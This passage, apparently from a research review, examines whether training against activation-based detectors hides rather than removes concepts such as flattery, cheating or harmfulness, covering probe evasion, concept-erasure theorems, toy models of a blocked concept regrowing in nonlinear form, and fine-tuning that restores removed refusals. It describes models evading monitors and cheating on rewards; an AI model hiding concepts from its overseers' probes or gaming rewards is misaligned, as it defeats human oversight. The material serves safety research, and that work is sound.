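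Whether a suppressed concept is still in the model matters more now that models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team is increasingly concerned that reading outputs and written reasoning will miss problems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems without spelling out the steps, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If developers come to depend on detectors that read activations, spoiling those detectors would do more harm.

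The measurements support part of Mowshowitz's objection. A developer can't tell from a low score alone whether the behaviour has improved or the detector has failed, and detectors did fail when gradients passed through them. But the damage was usually confined to the original probe. Fel and colleagues at Goodfire conclude that developers should study the forms evasion takes, because each one they observed left a trace that a suitable monitor could detect. Libon and colleagues regard their results as evidence against a blanket ban, and they agree with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. His *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026) argues for more research on the benefits and on the risks to interpretability tools.

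Much of the disagreement is about whether a refitted probe is an adequate replacement. In the experiments, the researchers knew which concept they had trained against and had labelled examples of it. A developer worried about an unfamiliar kind of deception has neither, so the finding that refitting works does not help them, and they may have to rely on a probe from before training. Using the probe's score only as a reward helps more, since it preserved most of the original probe's accuracy. However, the model can still evade the probe by changing the text it writes, as happened when longer harmlessness training led to moralising answers.

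Fel and colleagues also argue that refusing to train on internal signals does not keep a model easy to monitor. When developers adjust rewards after seeing a model cheat, they put indirect pressure on whatever revealed the cheating, and reinforcement learning that rewards only results does nothing to keep the model's reasoning legible. This is a fair point about written reasoning, but their own measurements support it less for probes. Two methods that trained on judgements of the harmful text left the original harmfulness probe at 0.86–0.87, within 0.01 of its value before training. These methods reduced harmful answers much less than training on internal signals did, so developers would have to weigh better behaviour against some loss of monitoring.

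Longer or larger-scale training could change this balance. Most of the harmfulness measurements came after 50 updates, and the original probe on Mistral did much worse after 400. Fel and colleagues say that nonlinear encodings develop more slowly than shifts to a new linear direction, so short experiments may show mostly linear shifts, which refitting the probe can repair. They treat monitorability in the largest models and longest training runs as an open question. A direct test would train a large model against one detector for as long as a commercial developer would, then ask a separate team to find the remaining misconduct without telling them what the detector targeted.

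## Theorems about erasing a concept from a representation

If one probe fails to find a concept in the activations, another probe might still find it. A theorem about concept erasure can establish that no probe in a whole class will find it, as long as the activations meet the theorem's conditions.

### Equal averages and linear probes

The strongest exact result covers linear probes. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved it in *LEACE*, the paper that introduced the erasure method of that name. Let z be an activation and c its label, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Three statements are equivalent:

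- For every convex loss, no linear probe predicts c with a lower average loss than the best constant guess.
- The average activation is the same with the concept as without it.
- Every number in the activation has zero covariance with c.

A constant guess ignores the activation and gives every example the same probability, such as 50% if half of the examples contain the concept. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction never exceeds the average loss of the individual predictions. Squared error and cross-entropy (the −log P loss) are convex. Belrose and colleagues call activations that meet these conditions linearly guarded. Their result extends to concepts with more than two values.

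When examples with and without a concept have the same average activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant prediction. A linear probe's average prediction for each group equals its prediction for that group's average activation, so both groups have the same average prediction. Because the loss is convex, giving that prediction to every example would not increase the average loss.

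For the converse, start a logistic probe, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, at zero weights. It then predicts p, the share of examples with the concept. The slope of its cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is

E[(p − c) z] = −Cov(z, c) = −p(1 − p) m,

where m is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. If m is not zero, a small step along m lowers the loss, and the probe beats the constant guess.

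### The smallest edit

An edit of the form r(z) = Az + b, with a matrix A and a vector b, turns the difference of means m into Am. It therefore hides the concept from linear probes exactly when Am = 0. Many edits do this, including one that replaces every activation with zeros. LEACE is the edit of this form with the smallest average squared change to the activations. For a concept with two values, the formula simplifies to

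r(z) = z − [ q·(z − μ) / (q·m) ] m, with q = Σ⁻¹m,

where μ is the average of all activations and Σ their covariance matrix. The vector q points along the best linear probe. LEACE thus reads the concept with the probe and removes it along the difference of means.

For the six invented answers, m = (2, 0) and μ = (2, 1). The two numbers have variances of 1.67 and 0.67 and a covariance of 0.67, which gives q = (2, −2) and q·m = 4. The flattering answer at (3, 1) has q·(z − μ) = 2, so LEACE subtracts half of m and moves the answer to (2, 1). The plain answer of the same length, at (1, 1), has q·(z − μ) = −2, so LEACE adds half of m and also moves it to (2, 1).

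| Length | Plain, before | Flattering, before | Both, after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Medium | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Long | (2, 2) | (4, 2) | (3, 2) |

Every activation moves by 1, so the average squared change is 1. Setting the first number to its overall average would also equalise the two groups, but the average squared change would be 1.67 because that edit also removes the first number's information about length. In this example, even a nonlinear probe can no longer detect flattery, because the edited points from the two groups coincide. LEACE does not guarantee this in general.

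No other edit of this form is smaller, which can be shown by rescaling the activations by Σ^(−1/2) so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Only the coordinate along the rescaled m then covaries with the concept. LEACE deletes this coordinate and undoes the rescaling. The other coordinates are uncorrelated with the deleted one, so no weighted sum of them could restore part of it and make the edit smaller. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same edit is the smallest under every squared distance that comes from an inner product, so the developer does not have to decide which directions matter more.

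The edit removes few directions in practice. LEACE removed 17 directions to erase 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT. An older method, which repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its direction, removed 360 directions and still left the concept readable above chance.

Belrose and colleagues also edited every layer of several language models. They fitted each layer's edit after editing the layers below it, because a change in one layer alters the activations above. Erasing information about parts of speech this way raised the prediction loss of a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69, which suggests that the model relied heavily on parts of speech.

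### What equal averages leave open

The theorem concerns average loss, and a linear score can classify or rank examples well without lowering that loss. Suppose the activation is a single number. For flattering answers it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest, and for plain answers it is −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the rest. Both groups average 0, so no linear probe has a lower average loss than a constant guess. Yet labelling every positive number as flattering gives the right answer 90% of the time, and using the number as a score gives an AUROC of 0.81. A confident probe would have a higher average loss than a constant guess because its losses on the rare extreme values would be so large. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC. The 0.59 that a refitted linear probe reached on the bird backgrounds after LEACE is therefore compatible with the theorem.

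Developers also have to estimate the averages from examples. Suppose an activation has 4,096 uncorrelated numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the developer estimates m from 10,000 examples per group. The error in each number is about 0.014, but the errors together form a vector of length 0.9. LEACE removes the estimated m, so a difference of length about 0.9 remains between the true averages. A linear probe trained on far more data could then reach an AUROC of about 0.74. If the developer estimated m from a million examples per group, the probe's AUROC would be about 0.53.

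The largest gap is nonlinear encoding. Let the activation be a pair of normally distributed numbers (x, y), each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In flattering answers they have a correlation of 0.8, so the points spread along the line x = y. In plain answers the correlation is −0.8, and the points spread along x = −y. Both groups average (0, 0), so m = 0 and LEACE changes nothing. But x and y have the same sign with probability

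1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π ≈ 0.80

in flattering answers and 0.20 in plain ones, so the sign of the product xy reveals the class about 80% of the time.

As with the bird backgrounds, a single ordinary layer can turn this difference in spread into a difference in averages. The quantity |x + y| − |x − y| has the same sign as xy. For example, it is 2 at (2, 1) and −2 at (2, −1). Four units that each calculate max(0, a weighted sum) can produce it.

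### Later classifiers that recover the concept

After erasing a concept, developers may train another classifier on the edited activations for a different task. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) studies whether that classifier's answers can reveal the concept. A log-linear model turns weighted sums into probabilities, as a logistic probe does. The paper measures how many bits such a model gains about the concept compared with guessing from the concept's overall frequency, and calls a representation ε-guarded if the gain is below ε. For a concept with two equally common values, the gain is at most 1 bit.

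If the later classifier gives only yes-or-no answers, they also reveal less than ε. A linear reader of such an answer, combined with the classifier that produced it, is equivalent to a single thresholded linear classifier on the activation. Guardedness already limits classifiers of that kind. The proof requires every reader to report a probability of either δ or 1 − δ.

The theorem needs this restriction. The activation with values 1, −9, −1 and 9 is perfectly guarded against ordinary logistic probes, but a classifier that answers "yes" to positive numbers still gives about 0.53 bits of information about the concept. Applying LEACE is therefore not enough to meet the theorem's conditions. A second version of the theorem uses accuracy instead. If the concept's two values are equally common and no linear classifier predicts them with more than 50% + ε accuracy, then the share of "yes" answers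 from any later linear classifier differs between the two groups by at most 2ε, or four percentage points at ε = 0.02.

With more than two possible answers, the protection can fail completely. Suppose x and y always have the same sign in flattering answers and opposite signs in plain ones. A classifier with four outputs can compute the scores

x + y, −x + y, −x − y and x − y

and choose the output with the highest. At (2, 1) the scores are 3, −1, −3 and 1, so the winning output identifies the quadrant where both numbers are positive. Each score is a weighted sum, and a linear probe learns nothing from it. Picking the largest is a nonlinear step that reveals the quadrant, and the quadrant reveals the concept. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove that this is possible whenever straight boundaries divide the activations into regions that each contain only one value of the concept. Earlier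 work had assumed that the last layer of a language model could not recover a linearly erased concept because the layer is linear, but that layer ends by choosing among thousands of tokens.

They tested this on BERT's representations of short biographies, after erasing gender with a method that protects against linear readers. Classifiers with four to eight outputs could recover gender almost completely. But these classifiers had been trained to leak it, so the result is an upper limit on leakage from classifiers trained only on their own task. In a separate experiment, ordinary profession classifiers with two outputs leaked little.

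Belrose and colleagues measured ordinary leakage on the same collection of biographies by comparing how often a profession classifier was right for men and for women in the same profession. LEACE reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they trained a new profession classifier on the erased activations.

A likely reason is that equal averages over the whole dataset don't imply equal averages within each profession. Suppose half of the men and half of the women are nurses and the rest are surgeons. One number in the activation averages 1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons. Its overall average is 0 for both men and women, but within each profession their averages differ by 2. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes guardedness over a whole dataset from guardedness within each class of the later task.

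### Protection against every reader

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) stopped particular nonlinear predictors from predicting a concept, but other nonlinear predictors could still predict it. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the activations, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could store the concept in encrypted form.

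If a representation is statistically independent of a concept, meaning it has the same distribution whether or not the concept is present, no function of the representation can detect the concept. Replacing every activation with the same constant achieves independence but also removes all other information, so the difficulty is erasing the concept while keeping the rest.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) gives conditions under which a representation loses a concept and nothing more. The paper assumes that each activation is z = f(u, c), where c is the concept and u is everything else. It also assumes that u and c are independent and that f maps different pairs (u, c) to different activations. An encoder turns z into a new representation e, and a decoder reconstructs z from e and c. If the reconstruction is always exact and e is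 independent of c, then e keeps all the information in u.

The decoder can rebuild the activation from e and c, so e must supply the information missing from c, which is u. Because e is independent of c, it carries no information about c. In the six invented answers, u is the length, c is flattery, and the second number of the activation alone can serve as e. This number has the same distribution in both groups, and (e + 2c, e) rebuilds the activation. If the six activations are equally likely, they carry log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. Of these, e keeps log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 and leaves out the one bit that encodes flattery.

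In practice, Simai and colleagues train the encoder and decoder to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the dependence between e and c. When computed on the whole distribution, the penalty is zero only if e and c are independent, but training uses finite samples and may stop at an imperfect solution. They state that their guarantee covers representations that meet the conditions, not whether training finds one.

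They also give a bound for imperfect reconstruction. Suppose the average squared reconstruction error is at most η and, for a given concept value, a change in the activation changes the recovered u by at most L times as much. One can then recover u with an average squared error of at most L²η, or 0.09 for η = 0.01 and L = 3. This limits how much useful information the encoder loses, but not how much of the concept remains when independence is only approximate, which matters more to a developer worried about leaks.

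After erasure, new classifiers trained on BERT's representations of the biographies identified gender with about 56% accuracy, roughly chance, and profession with about 74%. With two versions of the previous best method, gender accuracy was the same but profession accuracy was only 56% and 61%. On representations from a LLaMA model, classifiers still identified gender about 63% of the time, so some information about gender remained.

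The assumption that u and c are independent is strong, and the biographies violate it because some professions have many more women than others. Suppose 9% of women and 1% of men are nurses. If a representation is independent of gender, any classifier using it must label equal shares of women and men as nurses. If there are as many women as men, it will be wrong about at least 4% of people. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible in such cases. In their simulation, a slight dependence between u and c caused only a slight loss.

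### An impossibility claim for harmful concepts

Harmfulness is closely tied to the rest of a request's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude that erasing harmful concepts from a language model while keeping its harmless abilities is feasible in the linear setting but infeasible in the general nonlinear one (*Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*). The version presented at ICML 2026, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, keeps this conclusion.

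The LEACE theorem covers linear erasure, which requires zero covariance between the edited activation and the concept. Zero covariance protects only against linear predictors, although Yang, Chen and colleagues describe the edited activation as independent of the concept. A 2025 theorem covers nonlinear erasure, which requires full independence. It allows any function as an edit and assumes that the activations have finite variance and are statistically dependent on the concept. Under these assumptions, any non-constant edit that achieves independence produces a larger average squared change than replacing every activation with the overall average.

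This is too strong as stated. The six invented answers are a counterexample because they satisfy every assumption, yet LEACE makes them independent of flattery at a cost of 1, while replacing them all with (2, 1) costs 2.33. The conditions of Simai and colleagues describe a family of further cases in which an edit can remove the concept and keep the rest.

A weaker claim still holds. Erasing a concept loses some of the harmless content when the two depend on each other. The summary of the conference version attributes the difficulty to this kind of entanglement. In the nurse example, erasure leads to an error rate of at least 4%, which is far from a total loss. The loss could be much greater for harmful requests. The subject of a question about making a poison is a large part of what makes it harmful, so a representation independent of harm could not keep the subject intact.

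Yang, Chen and colleagues propose to disentangle the two by training the model to name the unsafe concepts in a request before it decides how to respond. They expect this to concentrate information about harm in a direction that a linear edit can remove. They analyze a simplified model with one output that predicts harm and another that chooses the reply, and prove that wherever training converges, the covariance between the activation and the harm label lies along the weights of the harm output. For a yes-or-no label, however, this covariance is always a single direction. It also reflects only the information that linear predictors can use, so nonlinear information about harm could remain elsewhere in the activation.

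One intervention adds learned vectors to the outputs of attention heads. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, training it on the rewritten data instead of ordinary data reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) from 44.9% to 10.4%. The average score on mathematics and programming barely changed, from 43.6% to 44.3%. Another method, which edited the activations without any training, held the jailbreak success rate to 9.3% but cut the average score to 7.3%. These results support the training method, but they are not evidence for or against the impossibility claim, because the tests count successful attacks and do not measure independence.

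### Image generators and their detectors

Some guarantees depend on an assumption about a detector. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, remove concepts such as nudity from a text-to-image model without changing its weights. The model first turns a prompt into a list of numbers, the embedding, which then guides the drawing of the image. The method computes α, the cosine of the angle between this embedding and a concept direction, and converts it into an estimate of whether the concept is present:

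ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − β)/γ)),

where β is a threshold and γ sets how sharply the estimate switches from 0 to 1. If ρ is at least 0.5, the method subtracts ρ times the concept direction from the embedding.

One of their theorems assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, α is at least β + ε for a prompt with the concept and at most β − ε for a prompt without it. For prompts that meet these bounds, a small enough γ brings ρ as close as the developer likes to 1 if the concept is present and to 0 if it is absent. If ε = 0.06 and the developer wants ρ to be within 0.05 of the correct value, γ must be at most 0.06 / ln 19 ≈ 0.02. The researchers use γ = 0.02.

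The proof only rearranges the formula for ρ, so all the uncertainty lies in the separation, which Xiong and colleagues support by measuring α on sample prompts. A user who writes prompts to evade the threshold may produce values of α unlike those in the sample. The theorem also concerns only the estimate ρ, and the generator can still draw a concept that the edited embedding no longer contains, for example by adding trees to a scene with a road. They therefore offer a second pass in which an image detector checks the result and the method edits the prompt again.

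Their tests are encouraging. Hostile prompts succeeded in 4 of 380 attempts in one attack and in none in another. On 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests, a nudity detector found 1 instance of nudity, compared with 751 for the original model. These results cover only the tested prompts, and the theorem does not extend them to new attacks.

*FADE* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) trains the detector along with the generator. The detector learns to predict whether the prompt contained the concept, and the generator learns to fool it. The paper proves that the images are independent of the concept at equilibrium. As with the encoder of Simai and colleagues, training may not reach this equilibrium.

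### The four questions for each theorem

| Theorem | What it covers | Inputs | Readers | Assumptions and chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE (Belrose and colleagues) | Edited activations at one layer | Average over the distribution used for the edit | Linear probes, judged by convex loss | Exact means and covariances; no failure probability for estimated ones |
| Yes-or-no answers (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell) | Answers of a later linear classifier | Average over the guarded distribution | Log-linear readers of the answers | Readers report one of two probabilities; leakage stays below ε |
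| Several answers (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell) | Existence of a classifier that leaks | Data in which each region has one concept value | A log-linear reader of the chosen answer | Enough outputs for the regions; does not predict what ordinary training produces |
| Nonlinear erasure (Simai and colleagues) | A new representation | Average over the whole distribution | Every reader | Concept independent of the rest, perfect reconstruction, exact independence; no probability that training achieves them |
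| Impossibility (Yang, Chen and colleagues) | Every edit that achieves independence | Any distribution in which activations depend on the concept | Every reader | False as stated; needs a condition on how the concept and the other content are entangled |
| Presence estimate (Xiong and colleagues) | The estimate for a prompt, before the image exists | Prompts like those in the sample | None, since it does not cover the images | The detector separates the prompts; fails with probability up to δ for each kind |
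| Detector equilibrium (Fu and colleagues) | Generated images | Prompts with the concept and matched neutral ones | Every reader of the images | Training reaches equilibrium; no probability that it does |

The theorems about editing activations describe a network at one moment. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a network that kept training under such an edit would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

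## Mathematical models of training when a concept is blocked

Fel and colleagues built a model simple enough to solve by hand to study how a network responds if it keeps training after a concept is erased. They deleted the direction that represents an unwanted concept, continued training, and tracked where the model represented the concept.

### A network with one blocked direction

The input x is a list of independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. All but one are core features, which the model should use. The other, f, is the unwanted concept, say how flattering an answer is. The model predicts a number y, such as a rater's score, in three steps:

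1. An encoder, a matrix of weights W, turns the input into an activation z = Wx. The column W_f holds the weights that read f.
2. A projection P deletes the direction along which W_f points when the developer intervenes, leaving h = Pz. P then stays fixed.
3. A linear head with weights w gives the prediction ŷ = w·h.

The developer switches the projection on after training, when the model already makes the best linear prediction, in which f has weight β_f. At the start, every feature has its own direction in the activation, which stands in for the effect of pretraining. A two-layer linear network trained from small weights would instead put every feature along one direction, and the projection would then delete the core features too. A projection corresponds to an extremely strong penalty, and with a linear head it gives the same training path as an infinitely strong reliance penalty.

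Let δ = ŷ − y be the error and ½δ² the loss. Because ŷ = w·PWx, the gradient of the loss is δ(Pw)xᵀ for W and δPWx for w. Gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way, averaged over the examples:

dW/dt = −(Pw) E[δxᵀ] and dw/dt = −PW E[δx].

Both changes lie entirely in the space that P keeps. The parts of W and w along the deleted direction therefore never change, and the old encoding of flattery stays in z exactly as it was. The column that reads flattery changes by

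dW_f/dt = −(Pw) E[δf].

Before the intervention, E[δf] is zero, since otherwise training could still have lowered the loss. The projection removes the term β_f·f from the prediction, so E[δf] becomes −β_f, and W_f starts to grow along Pw at rate ‖Pw‖β_f. The head applies the same weights Pw to this new encoding, so flattery's influence on the output starts to grow at rate ‖Pw‖²β_f.

Neither factor is small. The head reads the core features through Pw, so the projection has to leave Pw in place, and β_f is large whenever the concept is useful for the task. If some of the concept survives the projection, regrowth starts from a higher level but proceeds at nearly the same speed.

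### Six steps of regrowth

Suppose the only core feature is g, the correctness of an answer, and raters score answers as y = g + f. The activation has two numbers, z₁ = g and z₂ = f, and the head adds them. The projection deletes z₂, so the output is w₁z₁, with w₁ = 1. The table shows gradient descent with a step size of 0.1.

| Step | Weight of g in z₁ | Weight of f in z₁ | w₁ | Effect of g on output | Effect of f on output |
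|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| End | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first step, E[δf] = −1, so the weight of f in z₁ rises by 0.1 × 1 × 1. After six steps the output depends on flattery half as much as it did before the intervention, and the dependence eventually returns completely.

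Meanwhile z₂ still equals f and the head's weight on it is still 1. If the developer removes the projection, the output becomes g + 2f, so the model relies on flattery twice as much as it did originally.

### Why the new encoding mixes with the core features

Every column of W moves along the same direction, Pw, so the model relearns flattery along the direction through which the head reads the core features. At the end of the example, z₁ is 0.84(g + f). A developer who looks for flattery again will find it along z₁, and projecting out that direction also deletes correctness. With longer training and more dimensions in the activation, the directions for flattery and correctness slowly separate.

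The overlap also appeared in real image classifiers. When Fel and colleagues applied LEACE to the last layer of DINOv2 and ResNet-50, refitting it at every step, the cosine between the background and bird directions rose from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2 and from 0.14 to 0.44 in ResNet-50. But in the OLMo sycophancy experiment, the corresponding cosines stayed below 0.1, so a penalty along a refreshed direction was less likely to damage useful features.

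### Stopping before the concept returns

The model can also compensate for a blocked concept by relying more on core features that correlate with it. Suppose flattery has correlation ρ with friendliness, a permitted feature. After the projection, training first increases the model's reliance on both, at a rate proportional to 1 + ρ. It then shifts weight from friendliness back to flattery, at a rate proportional to 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.95 the second phase is 39 times slower than the first, so there is time to stop training between them.

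Fel and colleagues calculate what happens if training stops when the reliance on friendliness peaks. At a correlation of ρ = 0.95, training has by then removed 98% of the loss that the projection added, and the model's reliance on flattery is 53% of the original. If flattery were an independent concept, removing that much of the loss would require 86% of the original reliance. The benefit shrinks quickly as the correlation falls. At ρ = 0.5, the same formulas give 62% reliance, compared with 67% for an independent concept, and 11% of the added loss remains.

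The conclusion is that such interventions suit short fine-tuning better than pretraining. The calculation holds the learning speeds constant to simplify the equations, but simulations with a logistic loss show the same two phases. In a real model, a developer wouldn't know the correlation or the speeds, so they would have to find the stopping point by measuring reliance during training.

### What changes in a residual network

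Language models and most modern image models are residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a running total. If the projection acts on the total after layer j, the gradient passes back through the running total unchanged, so every layer up to j receives the same push to rebuild the concept along directions that the later layers use.

The component along the deleted direction stays unchanged only in the output weights of layer j. Earlier layers can still write the concept along that direction. Layers above j read the projected total but add their outputs to the unprojected one, so they can also write the concept back along that direction. Keeping the concept out would require a projection after every later layer, and even then an attention head could copy it from another token.

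The model is most useful in practice for deciding how often to update the intervention. In the Waterbirds experiment with a fixed direction, the network came to represent the background elsewhere in the activation, while the penalty still acted on the old direction. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps tracked this change, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%. But each update also removes information the network had just started to use, which raises the task loss again and restarts the pressure to rebuild that information.

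### Refitting the projection

To see where repeated updates lead, Fel and colleagues trained a small residual network with 32-dimensional activations on a yes-or-no task with six core features and one unwanted feature. The network had a layer of ReLU units, which each compute max(0, a weighted sum), before the projection, another layer after it, and a linear head that gave the answer. It trained for 10,000 steps without an intervention and for 6,000 steps with one. Every K steps, the researchers refit the projection to the direction in which the unwanted feature moved the activations on average at that point.

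They then measure how well new probes can read the feature, using R², the share of its variation that a probe explains. They also erase the feature's current direction once more and measure the network's accuracy. If accuracy drops to what the core features alone allow, the network relies on a linear encoding of the feature. If accuracy stays high, the network uses the feature in a form the erasure does not remove.

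| Refits | Runs | Linear probe, R² | Accuracy after a new erasure | Best accuracy without the feature | Best accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 20 steps or more | 1 | 0.90–0.93 | about 0.50 | 0.652 | 0.806 |
| Every 10 steps or fewer | 1 | at most 0.014 | 0.80 | 0.652 | 0.806 |
| Never | 5 | 1.00 | 0.57–0.60 | 0.608 | 0.792 |
| Every 20 steps, first few hundred steps | 5 | 0.89–0.98 | at least 0.60 | 0.608 | 0.792 |
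| Every 20 steps, last 2,000 steps | 5 | 0.12–0.27 | 0.79 | 0.608 | 0.792 |

When the erasure was refit infrequently in the single run, the feature returned in a form that a linear probe could recover. Each new erasure then cut accuracy to about 0.50, below the 0.652 achievable with the core features alone, because it also deleted core features. When the erasure was refit frequently, linear probes recovered almost nothing of the feature, but the network was about as accurate as it could be with full use of it. A nonlinear probe still recovered the feature with an R² of 0.99.

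The boundary between these outcomes is uncertain. Refits every 20 steps produced a linear encoding in the single run, but a nonlinear one after 600 to 800 steps in all five runs of the second experiment. The exact refit interval therefore matters less than the general pattern that frequent refits and long training favour the nonlinear encoding.

Comparing the model's accuracy with the best accuracy possible without the feature exposes the hidden reliance. The researchers can calculate that best accuracy in the toy task, but in a real task a developer would need something like a model trained on data where the concept is uninformative. If such data were available, the projection might not be necessary.

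### How a product stores the concept

The network hides the feature by multiplying it with a core feature. Suppose f and g are each 1 or −1, independently and equally often, and the activation contains g and the product fg:

| f | g | fg | ½(\|g + fg\| − \|g − fg\|) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

As in the earlier examples of nonlinear encoding, no weighted sum of g and fg predicts f, but a few ReLU units in the next layer can recover f with the formula in the last column.

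In the trained network, the part of the activation that carries the concept is approximately

f · (v·x_c) / ‖x‖,

where x_c stands for the core features, v for a fixed direction among them and ‖x‖ for the length of the whole input. A few terms of this form explain 92–94% of the variance of that part.

ReLU units already produce a product of the core feature g and the unwanted feature f, so training does not have to create one. For example, if a unit computes max(0, g + f), raising f from −1 to 1 raises its output from 1 to 3 when g = 2 but leaves it at 0 when g = −2. The projection deletes the average rise, which is 1. The remaining response is +1 when g = 2 and −1 when g = −2, so its sign depends on the core feature. Even in an untrained network, a nonlinear probe read the unwanted feature with an R² of 0.94–0.95 after a linear erasure. Refitting makes the remaining part of the activation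 about three times larger relative to the whole and trains the layer above to decode it.

A linear head can't use the product, and training can't change that. Just after the erasure, with the core features fitted exactly, the error that involves the concept is −β_f·f. The gradient on a linear head's weights for the code is therefore proportional to the average of f times the code, which is zero because the projection has removed every linear relation to f. Removing the layer above the projection and refitting the projection every 20 steps reduced accuracy to chance, because the network kept rebuilding the concept on top of the core features and each refit deleted both.

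This also explains why the nonlinear encoding develops late. Strengthening the code does not help until a later layer can decode it, and a decoder does not help until the code is strong enough. The linear encoding has no such delay because the head already reads along Pw.

### How well larger models match

The linear part of the theory fits the larger experiments well. In the bird, sycophancy, cheating and harmfulness experiments, the concept's direction moved during training, and a refitted linear probe could usually still detect the concept. In OLMo, the largest weight changes were in the few layers just before the penalty, which is consistent with the pressure an intervention puts on the layers below it.

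There is less evidence for the nonlinear part. The background that survived LEACE in the middle of DINOv2 could be read only from the spread of the activations, as a product would be, but this does not establish that the network used the same formula. In the harmfulness experiment, training worked against a probe refitted after every update, the condition that produced the product code in the toy network. Yet a nonlinear probe beat a linear one by only 0.02–0.04 in AUROC, about the same as without any penalty. Unlike the toy experiment, this one penalised a score instead of deleting a direction, and its runs were short, so either difference could explain the result.

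Fel and colleagues do not claim that their list of mechanisms is complete. For example, the gradient-times-input penalty made the bird classifier's last layer stop representing the background altogether, which the projection argument does not predict.

### When the remaining task has no use for the concept

Regrowth requires that the concept help with the task. In the two-number example, with b standing for the weight of f in z₁,

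db/dt = w₁(β_f − w₁b).

At β_f = 1, b grows from zero until w₁b = 1. At β_f = 0 the equation becomes db/dt = −w₁²b, so any leftover encoding shrinks towards zero.

Samanta and colleagues prove a more general version of this second case. Let v be the vector that represents a suppressed feature in the network's activation, σ² the feature's variance and n the total number of outputs. If the feature is independent of the other features, the loss on the other outputs is

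L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv,

where H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Training therefore shrinks every part of v that they respond to and leaves the rest alone, which fits the shrinking vector in their 16-feature network. The proof holds the rest of the network fixed, and the paper notes that correlated features need not behave this way, so the result may not carry over to most concepts in a language model.

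For a concept that does help, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a nonlinear counterpart to the regrowth result. It proves that if a network has learned all but one of the features behind its training labels, fine-tuning recovers the missing one, using a number of examples roughly proportional to the input dimension. The theorem includes no penalty or projection, but it supports the same expectation that fine-tuning will teach a network a missing feature if the feature helps fit the data.

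### Edits built into the weights

A developer can also build the projection into the weights once, then release the model for others to fine-tune. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the refusal direction in five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights. On average, refusals of harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%, then returned to 61% after supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, of which about 0.1% were refusals. Fine-tuning had restored only 0.4% of the deleted weights' pattern, so the models were evidently refusing through a different mechanism.

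Refusal returned without a reversal of the edit, as the toy model would suggest. In the toy model, however, the old encoding stays unchanged because a projection keeps blocking the gradient. Here nothing stopped training from writing along the deleted direction again, and why it hardly did so remains unexplained. Glass and colleagues raise the possibility that the models used refusal circuits they already had.

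Reinforcement learning from human feedback left the refusal rate at 7%. The researchers attribute the difference to weaker pressure in that training, which included harmful prompts but no example refusals. That fits regrowth at a rate proportional to β_f, though the two kinds of training also differed in data and settings.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) studies a slower way for a protection to fail, during harmless fine-tuning whose first updates avoid the weight directions that safe behaviour depends on. Under three conditions on the shape of the loss, it proves that curvature bends later updates into those directions, and that the damage to alignment grows with the fourth power of training time. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, whereas in the toy model the influence of a blocked concept at first only doubles. Both results are reasons not to judge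 an intervention by its first few updates, and short tests are especially misleading under the fourth-power law.

### Theory of supplying a concept

In the one-parameter example of preventative steering, the loss ½(u + c − 1)² is lowest at c = 1 before training starts, the same coefficient at which the weights learn nothing. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested this relation on Qwen2.5-7B, using training answers that display an "evil" character. The general form is

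dL/dε = Σ ∇L·v,

where ε is the steering strength and the sum runs over the gradients at all tokens. The loss therefore reaches a minimum where the total push along v changes from strengthening the trait to weakening it.

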